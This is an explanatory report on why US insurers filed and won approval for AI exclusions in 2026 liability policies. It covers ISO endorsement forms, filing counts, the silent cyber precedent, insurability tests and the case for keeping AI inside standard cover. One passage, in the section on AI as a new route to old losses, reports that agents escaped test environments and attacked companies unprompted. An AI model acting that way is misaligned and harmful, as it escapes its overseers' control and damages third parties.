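# Silent cyber losses as the precedent for US insurers' 2026 exclusion of AI risk

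## Silent insurance cover and the AI exclusions approved in 2026

On 23 April 2026, the technology news site The Information reported in *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage* that US state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from the policies they sell to companies. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, three of the country's biggest business insurers, had all made such requests. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland had approved the most, according to the financial news site PYMNTS's summary of the findings, *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Insurers had begun filing the requests in August 2025, and some of the exclusions took effect in January 2026.

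US states regulate insurance, so an insurer that wants the same AI exclusion nationwide has to file it state by state. Before this round of filings, most business policies did not mention AI. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes those policies' blanket terms as "generally agreed to cover AI". The industry calls this silent cover, meaning cover that exists because a policy neither grants nor excludes a risk by name. Silent AI is silent cover for losses in which an AI system played a part.

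The term comes from silent cyber, which was silent cover for losses from cyber attacks or computer failure under property and liability policies that insurers had written without those losses in mind. Insurers responded by adding cyber exclusions to the old policies and selling cyber insurance separately. The argument from precedent is that silent AI will also leave insurers with unpriced losses unless they exclude AI before the large claims arrive. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) sees the same pattern repeating faster, and the law firm Fenwick and the insurance broker Gallagher also make the comparison.

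### How a general liability policy works

The exclusions that have drawn the most attention amend the commercial general liability (CGL) policy, the standard US policy covering businesses against claims by other people. In return for a premium, usually for a year of cover, the insurer defends the business against lawsuits and pays damages up to a limit, which might be $1 million for any one accident. The insurer bases the premium largely on the past cost of similar businesses' claims. If a new kind of loss occurs that nobody allowed for, the insurer still has to pay for it but has collected no premium towards it.

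A CGL policy has two main parts. Coverage A is for bodily injury and property damage, such as a visitor's broken leg or a neighbour's flooded basement. Coverage B is for what the policy calls personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation and some kinds of copying in advertisements. Each part begins with an insuring agreement, which is a broad promise to pay for a type of harm, followed by a list of exclusions that narrow that promise.

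Insurers rarely rewrite this text for a particular customer. Instead, they attach endorsements, which are separate forms that add, remove or change cover. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reprinted an assault and battery endorsement that carries the same January 2026 date as the AI forms and adds an item to the exclusions under Coverage A. An AI exclusion works the same way. The broadest standard version applies to both Coverage A and Coverage B, according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, a law firm's note for construction companies.

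Much of the wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, which drafts standard forms that insurers can adopt or adapt. ISO forms of some kind appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings*). That figure covers ISO forms in general, not AI exclusions, and its resemblance to the approval figure is a coincidence. A new ISO form can therefore spread quickly, but it applies only where an insurer chooses to use it.

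Insurers with a state licence, known as admitted insurers, generally have to file their policy forms with the state's insurance regulator. Some states require approval before an insurer may use a form. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big "I", the trade association of US independent insurance agents, explains that under "file-and-use" laws an insurer can treat a form as approved if the state does not reject it within a set time. Surplus lines insurers, which take on unusual risks outside the admitted market, have more freedom over their wording, so a count of state filings will miss some of the wording they use.

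### How silence creates cover

In a hypothetical case, a small shelving company asks a chatbot to write its assembly leaflet. The leaflet gives the load limit as 80 kilograms, although the engineers had said 30. A shelf collapses on a customer, who sues for $300,000. The company has a CGL policy with a $1 million limit and no wording about AI.

The company's lawyer would start with the insuring agreement. The customer suffered an accidental bodily injury while the policy was in force and wants damages. That is enough for Coverage A, which depends on the kind of harm, not the tool that helped cause it. None of the exclusions fits. In US courts, the insurer generally has to prove that an exclusion applies, and if the wording has two reasonable meanings, judges usually prefer the one that favours the policyholder, because the insurer chose the words. So the insurer pays for the defence and any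 damages, even though nobody there thought about chatbots when setting the premium. If the insurer had attached the broad ISO exclusion, it could have refused the claim on the ground that the injury arose out of generative AI.

Lawyers differ a little on how secure this cover is. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes partner at the law firm Lathrop GPM, told Carrier Management (2026) that traditional liability policies may cover AI risks because they do not explicitly exclude them. The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) write more firmly in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that several existing forms of liability insurance already cover AI liability silently.

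The cautious version is safer for any one claim. The absence of an exclusion helps a business only if its claim fits the insuring agreement, which can be hard to establish. CSIS cites a Delaware ruling of February 2026 that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of social media addiction claims, which the plaintiffs had pleaded as negligent design. The case concerned social media, not generative AI, so it doesn't settle the question for the shelving company, but it shows that a business can hold many policies and learn only in court that none of them applies.

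### From a draft to a customer's policy

An exclusion goes through four stages before an insurer can use it to deny a claim. Someone drafts it, an insurer files it with a state, the state approves it or lets it take effect, and the insurer attaches it to a customer's policy. The published numbers refer to different stages and are easy to mix up.

The drafting is well documented. Insurers had asked for a way to handle generative AI, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, and ISO wrote a set of optional endorsements with a January 2026 date. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, dates their publication to July 2025 and counts six forms in three versions:

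- CG 40 47, the broadest, removes cover for generative AI from both Coverage A and Coverage B.
- CG 40 48 removes it from Coverage B only.
- CG 35 08 removes it from the separate cover that businesses buy for harm caused by their products or by jobs they have finished.

Some insurers have written their own AI exclusions. W.R. Berkley's goes well beyond generative AI and is for policies that protect company directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans. According to CSIS, Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was also working on exclusions for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own.

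Filing began a month after ISO published the forms. Trades Coverage, an insurance agency and marketplace, made the fullest count by reviewing state filings up to 31 July 2026. Rosanes reports that it found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from none in mid-2025. Monthly supporting filings had peaked at 413 by February. Nearly all of the records, 3,955, were in kinds of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly buy.

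According to CSIS, the thousands of records come from more than 60 insurance groups, most of which used the ISO templates. One group can produce hundreds of records if it owns several insurance companies and each files two forms in 40 states. Insuraviews, a company that turns insurance filings into searchable data, found that seven insurers accounted for over 60% of the generative AI exclusions it tracked in early 2026, with Liberty Mutual and AXA alone responsible for almost 28%.

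Insuraviews reported a much lower approval rate than The Information. Its presenters said regulators had approved just over 41% of the forms filed between 1 January and 21 April 2026, while The Information reported a rate of more than 80% two days later. Insuraviews put outright rejections at under 1%, so approvals outnumbered rejections by more than 40 to one. More than half of the filings were neither approved nor rejected, presumably because they were still pending, had been withdrawn, or could go ahead without a formal decision. The two approval rates may also differ because The Information looked at large insurers and may have included requests from 2025, which had had longer to clear.

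Insurers file exclusions constantly. Insuraviews counted about 15,000 of all kinds in those same few months, on subjects from industrial chemicals to human trafficking. The approvals should therefore not be read as a considered judgment by the states that AI does not belong in business insurance. One Insuraviews presenter, judging from outside, thought regulators were treating the AI forms as an ordinary risk management tool, and found the low rejection rate unusual for something so new. Big "I", summarising the presenters' findings, reports that states refused AI exclusions because they were worded too broadly, defined generative AI poorly or not at all, removed the insurer's duty to defend, or conflicted with new state AI laws.

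Much less is known about the last stage, which is the one that matters to a business with a claim. Insurers can choose whether to use an approved form. Big "I" describes it as a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters, the people who decide which risks to accept and at what price, may apply only to some accounts. AIG, for example, filed an AI exclusion but, according to CSIS, has said it has no current plans to use it. In July 2026 Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Carrier Management that he did not yet know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin expected rapid adoption but thought its extent might not be clear until renewals, when most customers get new terms. She also saw reason for insurers to hold back, because a policy with a sweeping AI exclusion is harder to sell.

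Gallagher, which sees its clients' policies, writes in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear on CGL policies, but it gives no number. The firmest prediction came from George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of the AI insurance company Testudo, who said before the forms took effect that 95% of insurers would use them immediately. Testudo sells cover to the businesses that such exclusions would leave exposed, so it stood to gain from wide adoption.

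In September 2026, researchers at RAND, a US policy research organisation, said they had no data on how many carriers had adopted the ISO exclusions. The headline of a trade article published the same week, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), seems to contradict this, but the article's figure of 2,369 counts only the Trades Coverage records already in force by the end of July.

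Those are filings, not policies. A form in force is one that an insurer may use in a given state, and it could be attached to no policies there or to tens of thousands. The records also cover insurance other than CGL, such as professional liability and the umbrella and excess policies that pay once a CGL limit runs out. In the Insuraviews data, about 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies. The headline could well be true, and given the size of the companies involved it may even be an understatement, but a count of filings cannot prove it. RAND's answer is correct on this point.

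### Carriers that exclude, cover or stay silent

RAND researchers Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson spent much of 2026 reading lawsuits, incident records, state laws and insurers' filings. According to Hinton, their report, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, sorts insurers into three groups. The first excludes AI, through the ISO forms or broader wording such as Berkley's. The second expressly covers it, and includes Munich Re, the specialist company Armilla and some insurers that have added narrower AI terms to existing products. The third and largest group has done neither.

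RAND identified the excluding carriers from their filings in the admitted market, but it inferred the silent group by elimination, because insurers don't file anything to report that a policy has no wording on AI. RAND had found no standalone AI policy in the admitted filings, so it counted a carrier with no exclusion on record there as silent. One company can also belong to different groups for different products. For example, it might exclude AI from its directors' policies but leave its general liability policies unchanged.

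Classifying carriers by their filings probably understates how much silent cover is left, because an insurer that has filed an exclusion still provides the same silent cover until it attaches the form to its policies. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents, estimated the amount in a July 2026 report with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CSIS, the report put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in silent cover that no one had priced. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* adds that the report found this exposure concentrated in cyber, directors and officers, general liability and technology errors and omissions policies. AIUC has a commercial interest in the subject, and its estimate covers only AI agents, but the estimate is consistent in direction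 with RAND's finding.

The RAND researchers conclude that a business whose policy does not mention AI may still be covered for AI losses, but that a dispute is more likely. A business with an ordinary claim may reasonably expect its insurer to pay. Whether the insurer does will depend on what the injured person alleges and on how exclusions written for other purposes apply to a loss their drafters did not foresee.

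## The carriers' case for excluding AI before large claims arrive

Insurers that have filed AI exclusions have given only brief public reasons for them. Those reasons, together with what brokers, lawyers and reporters have added, make up an argument in five steps:

1. Insurers set the premiums on existing policies without AI in mind.
2. Because those policies do not mention AI, insurers would have to pay many AI claims anyway.
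3. There have been too few AI losses for insurers to work out a fair price for the risk.
4. Insurers waited in the same position with cyber, and it cost them.
5. Insurers should therefore exclude AI now and sell cover for it separately, at a price that reflects the risk.

The carriers have spoken mainly about unpriced risk and separate cover. The comparison with cyber comes almost entirely from other people.

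### Premiums that leave AI out

Chubb's chief executive, Evan Greenberg, told investors on a call in October 2026 that AI liability was a "growing and emerging exposure" that was "not contemplated in casualty underwriting to date", as Hemenway reported in *Chubb CEO Greenberg* (2026). Casualty underwriting is how insurers select and price the risks they take on in liability cover and some related lines. Verisk's Joe Lam similarly told Carrier Management that everyone accepts that AI will bring exposures "never contemplated before".

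Lockton Re, a broker of reinsurance (insurance for insurers), wrote in February 2026 that commercial general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Lockton Re expected a growing gap between what insurers meant to cover and what their wording covers, according to CSIS. Lockton's *Ready or Not* likewise describes the boundaries of coverage as blurred and understanding of the risks as still limited.

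AIG told the Illinois insurance regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that its potential to trigger claims would "likely increase over time", according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. This is a modest forecast, and AIG put no number on it in the words that have become public.

A few unexpected AI claims could turn an insurer's expected profit into a loss. Suppose it sells CGL policies to 10,000 small businesses for $1,000 each, collecting $10 million a year. Based on past claims, it expects to pay out $6.5 million and spend $3 million on running costs, leaving a $500,000 profit. Its customers then start using chatbots to write instructions and answer safety questions, and each year five of them face a $300,000 injury claim that would not otherwise have happened. Those claims cost $1.5 million, so the insurer loses $1 million a year.

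Once it notices, the insurer can raise prices only on policies it has yet to sell. The CGL policy that pays is usually the one in force when the injury happened, and the lawsuit may come years later. If the first lawsuits take three years to arrive, the insurer will have sold three years of policies at the old price and will owe $4.5 million on them. This delay is the best reason for acting before large claims appear, and it doesn't depend on the silent cyber precedent.

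The calculation holds only if the AI claims are additional to those that would have occurred anyway. Premiums are based on past claims, so they already account for a chatbot's mistake in a leaflet if an employee would otherwise have made the same one. In their reported remarks, neither Greenberg nor Lam estimated how many AI claims would be new.

Under a silent CGL policy, the insurer would generally have to pay these extra claims, and many customers expect it to. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) surveyed 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries, including the US. More than 60% of those at medium-sized and large firms believed their existing insurance already covered generative AI risks.

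Whether AI losses are covered is less clear for some policies than for the commercial general liability (CGL) policy. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that insurers did not write existing professional indemnity policies with the unpredictable output of language models in mind, so these policies may not cover errors in that output. This uncertainty also costs insurers money, because they have to pay lawyers to argue over what the policy means.

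### Too little loss history, and the Berliner test

An actuary pricing warehouse fires can use decades of claims, but businesses have used generative AI widely only since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. According to an article in an actuarial magazine, The Actuary's *Insights*, the average loss per incident is expected to be significant, but data for modelling it are scarce. CSIS reports that the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in its market in mid-2025 and cautioned that their answers reflected "views and opinions rather than data in most cases".

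Insurers have a standard checklist for deciding whether they can insure a new kind of risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set it out in his 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. Five of the nine criteria concern whether an insurer can calculate and bear the risk, two whether a market for the cover can work, and two whether society and the law will accept it.

Jia and colleagues applied the test to generative AI in October 2025 for the Geneva Association, a research body whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers. They rated generative AI on each criterion as posing minimal challenges, posing some challenges, or violating insurability under traditional insurance models. Violations appear as "fails" in the table.

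| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Finding on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Losses happen by chance, with some predictability | Hard to judge where nobody has checked the system's output systematically |
| Maximum possible loss | The worst case is one the insurer can afford | Fails: faulty code could cause massive disruption, and failures could spread across industries |
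| Average loss amount | A typical loss is moderate | Fails: misinformation and regulatory fines could be very costly |
| Loss frequency | Enough similar losses occur to estimate a rate | Too little data now, but enough losses likely in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The customer does not know far more than the insurer | Fails: insurers struggle to verify the risks and how businesses manage them |
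| Adequate premiums | The price covers losses and customers can afford it | Uncertainty may push prices too high for smaller businesses |
| Acceptable coverage limits | Limits are high enough to be useful | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | The cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is clear enough to define it | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

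CSIS's list of key judgments includes loss frequency among the three failed criteria and omits average loss amount, but its fuller discussion gives the same three as the table. The Geneva Association's own summary confirms the fuller discussion. CSIS counts five of the other criteria as under strain and one as satisfactory.

Information asymmetry is the best supported of the three failures. It can lead to moral hazard, where a business takes less care with its AI systems once an insurer is bearing the cost, and to adverse selection, where the businesses keenest to buy cover are the ones most likely to claim. In the Geneva Association's survey, businesses that used generative AI most often, or had already suffered severe failures with it, showed more demand for insurance, which hints at adverse selection.

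Tomo Asaka, a manager at the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, adds in a contribution to the report that outsiders can often assess a company's cyber risk from public data, but information about its AI tends to stay inside the company. The Lloyd's Market Association found that underwriters collected little data on customers' AI use when they sold a policy. Insurers could fix part of this problem by asking for more. According to CSIS, underwriters at the insurer Beazley now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover.

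Jia and colleagues have much weaker support for their judgment on average loss. They consider the average loss too large, but they also say that limited historical data make it hard to estimate. They give examples of what could go wrong but don't calculate an average.

CSIS cites four cases, with amounts ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for Air Canada to $1.5 billion for the AI company Anthropic, and attributes them all to AI confidently producing false content, but only two fit that description. Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount, and Google's AI search summary allegedly invented a lawsuit against a solar company, which is now seeking more than $110 million. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to fraudsters who used deepfakes of its executives, and Anthropic's settlement was over pirated books used in training. The amounts vary so widely largely because the cases involve different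 kinds of loss.

The carriers' argument about maximum possible loss is harder to dismiss. A fault in one widely used model could produce claims under thousands of policies at once, though how likely that is remains in dispute. A single disastrous claim against one small business cannot ruin an insurer, because a CGL policy caps what the insurer pays in damages.

The verdicts also cover much more than the policies that the ISO forms amend. Much of the damage in the Geneva Association's examples, such as regulatory fines, deepfake fraud and service outages, is not the kind of harm that a CGL policy insures. The verdicts also apply only to generative AI. Jia and colleagues consider traditional AI, which classifies or predicts within a narrow task, "relatively insurable". That supports the ISO forms, which exclude generative AI, more than W.R. Berkley's wording, which excludes claims over "any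 actual or alleged use" of AI.

The report describes its ratings as "inherently subjective" and offers them as a basis for discussion. The ratings are a reasonable, informed judgment that insurers would struggle to price generative AI in 2025, but they do not measure how much it will cost.

### Where the comparison with cyber comes from

Ryan Griffin, who arranges cyber insurance for large organisations, compares AI with cyber risk in Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* (2026). He recalls that when the NotPetya malware struck in 2017, companies without cyber insurance tried to claim on property policies that did not mention cyber attacks. The insurers resisted, and property underwriters then began to file cyber exclusions. "AI is on the same track," he writes, but at an earlier stage. He expects underwriters to act once a company suffers a big, visible AI loss and tries to collect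 on every policy it has.

On this account insurers excluded cyber only after the damage was done, and excluding AI now would avoid a repeat.

The carriers' reported statements do not cite cyber as a precedent. AIG's quoted words to the Illinois regulator do not mention it, and neither do Lam's remarks to Carrier Management. Greenberg came closest, saying that insurers had dealt with emerging liabilities "over the last 50 years" and that "there's a pretty good template to follow". Those 50 years would include cyber, but also pollution and asbestos, and he names none of them in Hemenway's report.

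W. Robert Berkley Jr., the chief executive of W.R. Berkley, took questions about AI the same week. He said his company had worked to make sure the exposure was "identified, understood, controlled" and that "we're getting paid for it" (Hemenway, 2026, *WR Berkley CEO Shares Insights on AI Adoption During Q3 Call*). He added that it used exclusions where appropriate. He was describing ordinary underwriting and did not appeal to an earlier disaster. His remarks are also slightly at odds with the company's sweeping exclusion, because an insurer that understands a risk and is charging for it has less need to exclude it. The most likely explanation is that the company does different things for different customers and types of policy.

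A few people at insurers have compared AI with cyber directly, but not to justify the US exclusions. Asaka mainly contrasted the two. He wrote that cyber insurance deals largely with attacks from outside, and that insurers have fairly well-established ways to score a company's defences. AI can also cause losses from within, through biased or invented output, and those losses are harder to identify and control. His view is relevant here because CSIS lists Tokio Marine among the groups that have filed AI exclusions in the US. If Asaka is right, AI is harder to insure than cyber, which strengthens the case for caution but makes cyber a less reliable guide to what happens next.

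Paul Lloyd of AIA Group, an Asian life insurer, drew a different lesson in the same Geneva Association report. He recalled that the first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, offered narrow cover with very low limits, and that insurers widened it as they gained experience. He was discussing how to start insuring a new technology, not how to exclude it from existing policies.

Shawn Ram, chief revenue officer of the cyber insurer Coalition, echoed the term "silent cyber" when he told Business Insurance that relying on "legacy wording or exclusions can lead to silent AI exposures" (*Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*). Ram, whose company sells policies with express AI wording, was criticizing unclear exclusions as well as old wording.

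The full comparison, in which silent cyber explains why insurers are excluding AI now, comes mainly from lawyers and analysts. In advice to policyholders, Jones Day (2026) likens the AI exclusions to what insurers have tried to do with pollution and cyber. Fenwick suggests that AI is following the same path as cyber. CSIS makes the strongest claim, calling the history of cyber insurance the industry's "dominant" mental model for AI, but it doesn't quote a carrier that uses that model.

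News reports have similarly attributed other motives to the carriers. PYMNTS inferred from the Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers filings that carriers were signalling they could not price the risk, and headed its report with that inference. A TechRepublic article, republished by InsuranceNewsNet as *Insurers Scale Back AI Coverage Amid Fears of Billion-Dollar Claims* (2025), attributed the AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley requests to months of internal analysis but quoted nobody from the three companies.

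The inference may well be correct. Many of the people who now write AI exclusions work for companies that went through silent cyber, and they probably remember it. But it is mostly other people who use the precedent to explain the carriers' behaviour, and the carriers' stated case doesn't depend on it. An insurer that has not priced a risk, and will not learn its cost for years, has reason to limit its exposure regardless of what happened in 2017. Cyber adds an example of silent cover leading to real claims, but the strength of that example depends on how large the claims were and whether insurers had failed to price the risk.

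### Excluding first and selling cover separately

Excluding AI from the standard policy is only part of the plan. Greenberg said he could imagine a combination of clearer wording, exclusions and "separate AI-related liability coverages", with underwriting and pricing that distinguish one business from another. He also expected certification standards for the use of AI to emerge and help underwriters choose between customers.

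Separate cover would address some of the problems that the Berliner test identifies. A CGL insurer prices cover for a bakery or a medical software company by business type and size, and may never ask what either does with AI. An insurer selling an AI policy can ask which systems the customer uses, who checks their output and what has gone wrong so far. It can set a low limit and raise it as it gains claims experience. It can also add up the limits on all its AI policies to find the most it could lose, which is very hard when the exposure is spread across policies of every kind that don't mention AI. Buyers might accept the extra cost. More than two thirds of respondents to the Geneva Association's survey said they would pay at least 10% more for generative AI cover, though Jia and colleagues found that figure surprisingly high and advised caution.

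However, if insurers have too little loss data to price AI risk within a CGL policy, moving it to a separate policy does not give them more. They would have to start by guessing at the risk and offering small limits at a high price, then improve from there. Until enough insurers are willing to do that, a business whose policy excludes AI may be unable to replace the cover it has lost.

The Geneva Association's report provides the most detailed support available for the claim that insurers cannot yet price generative AI, but it recommends that they start covering it anyway. Jia and colleagues urge insurers to define the risk's boundaries and pilot limited extensions of cover "before loss events force reactive responses", without waiting for perfect data. Defining boundaries could include an exclusion, but they advise beginning both steps at once, because insurers learn what a risk costs by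 insuring it.

Lam offered a different justification, which does not depend on separate AI cover ever appearing. Without exclusions, he told Carrier Management, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". For example, an underwriter may be happy to insure a roofing contractor against falls and damaged property but have no idea how much risk the contractor adds by using generative AI to draft its safety instructions. An underwriter who cannot exclude AI has to accept everything or refuse the customer, whereas an exclusion lets the contractor keep most of the cover it had last year.

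This is a good argument where an underwriter would otherwise refuse to sell the policy. But Lam, who was defending forms he had helped to write, gave no example of an underwriter who had refused. RAND found that the largest group of carriers had no AI wording, which suggests that most were still willing to sell policies without it in 2026. Lam's argument also leaves out the option of covering the AI risk and charging more for it. The lawyer Alana McMullin thought some insurers might do this to win customers from those that exclude it.

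Griffin's explanation is less flattering to insurers than Lam's. He writes in Risk & Insurance that general liability insurers are filing exclusions "mostly because they don't understand the exposure", and because excluding something new is easier than underwriting it. He also describes the earlier cyber exclusions as a way to "prop up a new product line". An insurer that sells both general and AI policies can charge separately for cover that the general policy used to include. This gives insurers a reason to exclude AI even if the risk turns out to be small, although the pricing problem may still be real.

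The case for filing an AI exclusion can be much stronger than the case for using it. AIG, for example, has filed one but has no plans yet to use it, and AI Central describes the filing as a request for future flexibility. That flexibility is useful because an insurer that waited for a large AI claim before filing would need time to get the form through each state, and could then add it only as policies came up for renewal. Filing early removes the first delay at little cost.

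AIG will still have to pay claims under its silent policies for injuries that happen before it attaches the exclusion. If it expected those claims to be large, it would have good reason to attach the exclusion now. Its decision to wait suggests that, for now, it would rather carry the unpriced risk than ask its customers to accept less cover.

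## The case for leaving AI inside standard policies

Most of the opposition to the exclusions comes from the brokers who arrange cover for insurance customers and the lawyers who pursue customers' disputed claims. They want insurers to keep paying for AI losses under ordinary policies and to clarify the wording. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue instead that the fear of AI being uninsurable is overdone. Their argument supports the brokers and lawyers less than it first appears to, because Abraham and Sharkey expect insurers to sell more express AI cover, which Chubb's chief executive has also said he can imagine.

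### AI as a new route to old losses

On 15 October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, told investors that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He said Marsh was "not trying to poke insurers" and wanted to discuss how AI might change their exposure, given "very limited claim activity to date", and to better understand how the risks add up across policies.

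Nick Studer, who runs the company's Marsh Risk business, explained the objection on the same call. He sorts AI risks into two categories. In the first, AI is an "elaboration or an evolution" of an existing risk. For example, a doctor who misreads a scan while using AI has still misdiagnosed a patient, and doctors have long bought malpractice insurance for that. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* gives the same example of traditional policies already covering AI. Studer said it would be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the causes of such losses, and that excluding them would lead to uncertainty, disputes and gaps in cover.

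Suppose the lawyer for the shelving company's injured customer alleges that the leaflet gave the wrong load limit and that the brackets were weak. A chatbot wrote the leaflet, an employee approved it, and a factory made the brackets. If the policy does not mention AI, the insurer can pay for the injury without working out how much each contributed. If the policy excludes AI, the chatbot's share of the blame may decide who pays the $300,000, so the insurer and the company both have reason to hire experts to argue about it.

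Studer's second category covers risks that expose gaps or flaws in existing insurance, which he sees as a chance to adapt the products. One such gap, according to Risk & Insurance, leaves a business "largely on [its] own today" if it pays for an AI tool that doesn't do what the seller promised. An exclusion would change little for these businesses, because most already have no cover for that loss.

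He was open to a third category, of risks unique to AI, but not certain that it exists. AI agents are the obvious candidate. According to Saini, OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their agents escaped controlled test environments and carried out cyberattacks on companies without instruction. Even these attacks seem to belong in the first category, because a company whose systems go down has suffered a familiar kind of loss. But an agent may do the damage using access that the company gave it, and a policy written for outside intruders may not fit. Insurers could deal with that by rewriting the definition of an attack.

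Doyle gave no figures for the number of claims. In a survey by Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. That could still mean few claims, because one broker may have hundreds of clients and not every loss leads to a claim. Risk & Insurance agrees with Doyle that losses have yet to appear at scale.

The carriers and Marsh draw different conclusions from the same shortage of claims. The carriers conclude that they can't price the risk, while Marsh sees no problem yet that calls for a broad exclusion. Marsh's conclusion is weaker, because liability claims arrive so late that having few of them in 2026 is poor evidence of what the policies sold in 2025 will eventually cost.

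### Exclusions that depend on how the harm happened

Lawyers for policyholders worry most about how much coverage a broad exclusion could remove. *The New AI Coverage Fight*, a client alert from the law firm Shumaker, observes that businesses think about insurance in terms of the harm, such as a lawsuit, a data breach or an injured customer. Insurers may increasingly ask whether AI contributed to the loss. AI is now part of customer service tools, hiring software, fraud monitoring and Microsoft Office, so a broad enough exclusion could give the insurer an argument "whenever AI appears anywhere in the factual background".

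Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026) gives the example of an exclusion for claims "in any way involving" generative AI. The firm finds it easy to imagine claims that involve generative AI somewhere in the chain of events.

Taken to its limit, this would leave a business paying for a nearly worthless policy, because the insurer could contest almost any claim. Neither firm goes that far, and it would be an exaggeration for the ISO general liability forms. If a customer slips on a wet floor, the shop's insurer can't refuse the claim just because the manager uses a chatbot every day. The danger is more realistic for policies that protect directors and professionals, where W.R. Berkley's much wider exclusion applies. Those claims are usually about decisions and advice, which people now often prepare with office software that includes AI.

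Shumaker advises businesses to ask for narrower wording on causation, an exception for AI used merely as a tool, and continued cover for legal defence and for non-AI causes of a loss. Haynes Boone reminds clients that policies are often negotiable, and that they should scrutinise any refusal based on an exclusion that no court has tested.

Haynes Boone concedes that success in negotiating policy wording can depend on how much the customer matters to the insurer. A roofing contractor who buys a standard policy through a local agent probably can't bargain over the wording as a multinational can. Nearly all of the filings that Trades Coverage counted were for the kinds of policy such businesses buy.

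### Clearer cover as the alternative

Standard policies can cover AI explicitly rather than silently. Brokers have criticised silent cover as well as exclusions. Lior and Madhok (2025) write in *Insuring the AI age*, an article for the broker WTW, that silent cover creates ambiguity.

Even without a new exclusion, insurers can use that ambiguity to resist a claim. Shumaker expects some to argue that an injury was not accidental because the business deployed the AI on purpose, or that an existing exclusion for professional services applies. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* points out that cyber insurance typically pays only after a security incident or a breach of personal data. A chatbot that invents a fact causes neither, so cyber insurance would typically not cover the resulting loss.

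Insurers could also have removed some silent AI cover by accident when they removed silent cyber cover. In 2024, Jones Day's *Anticipating Artificial Insurer Defenses* argued that commercial property insurance may pay when faulty AI damages a company's own buildings or products. But it warned that many property policies now exclude cyber losses or cap them at a small amount, and that those terms might apply to AI as well.

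Explicit policy wording would settle many of these arguments in advance. According to CSIS, the insurer CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026. AXA XL offers an addition to its cyber policies that covers problems such as poisoned training data, but Jia and colleagues note that it mainly suits companies that build their own generative AI and may not help those that only use services such as ChatGPT. In their survey, buyers were most likely to want generative AI included in cyber insurance, although over 40% also saw a place for a separate AI policy.

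Marsh is asking for something close to this. As a broker, it could also earn money by arranging separate AI policies, so its preference for adapting existing ones is not obviously self-serving.

### Abraham and Sharkey on whether AI can be insured

Abraham and Sharkey predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They start from the silent cover in existing liability policies and add that insurers have begun to sell "tiny bits" of affirmative cover, which expressly names the risk it insures. Cyber insurance began the same way and is now, by their figure, a $16.6 billion business in the US. They expect AI cover to develop similarly because the market has met the need created by other new forms of liability.

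Abraham and Sharkey want courts to anticipate the growth of affirmative AI cover instead of treating the present gaps as permanent. When judges decide whether a company should be liable for a new kind of harm, they may consider whether companies can insure against it. A judge who believed AI was uninsurable might hesitate to impose liability, and without liability the injured person would get nothing.

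They also want courts to divide AI liability into categories. A court ruling on a warehouse robot that breaks someone's arm need not decide what happens when a hiring tool discriminates against older applicants. Within one category, a court can ask whether insurers cover that harm, or are likely to, which is much easier to answer than whether "AI" is insurable.

A companion article, *Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026), takes the same approach and proposes different legal rules for different uses of AI and different harms. Negligence would govern some cases, and product liability or strict liability, which does not require proof of fault, would govern others. Legislatures would write the rules for some cases. The availability of insurance would help determine how much liability it is reasonable to impose.

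Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, also thinks the law should take account of insurance, but he worries more about its cost. Many legal scholars favour strict liability for companies that distribute AI commercially, because they expect victims to struggle to prove negligence when it is hard to see why an AI system did what it did. Geistfeld objects that a company's liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's own health insurance already covers. Customers pay for this overlap through higher prices, and strict liability would make it much larger. He concludes that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, unless the improvement in AI safety justified the expense.

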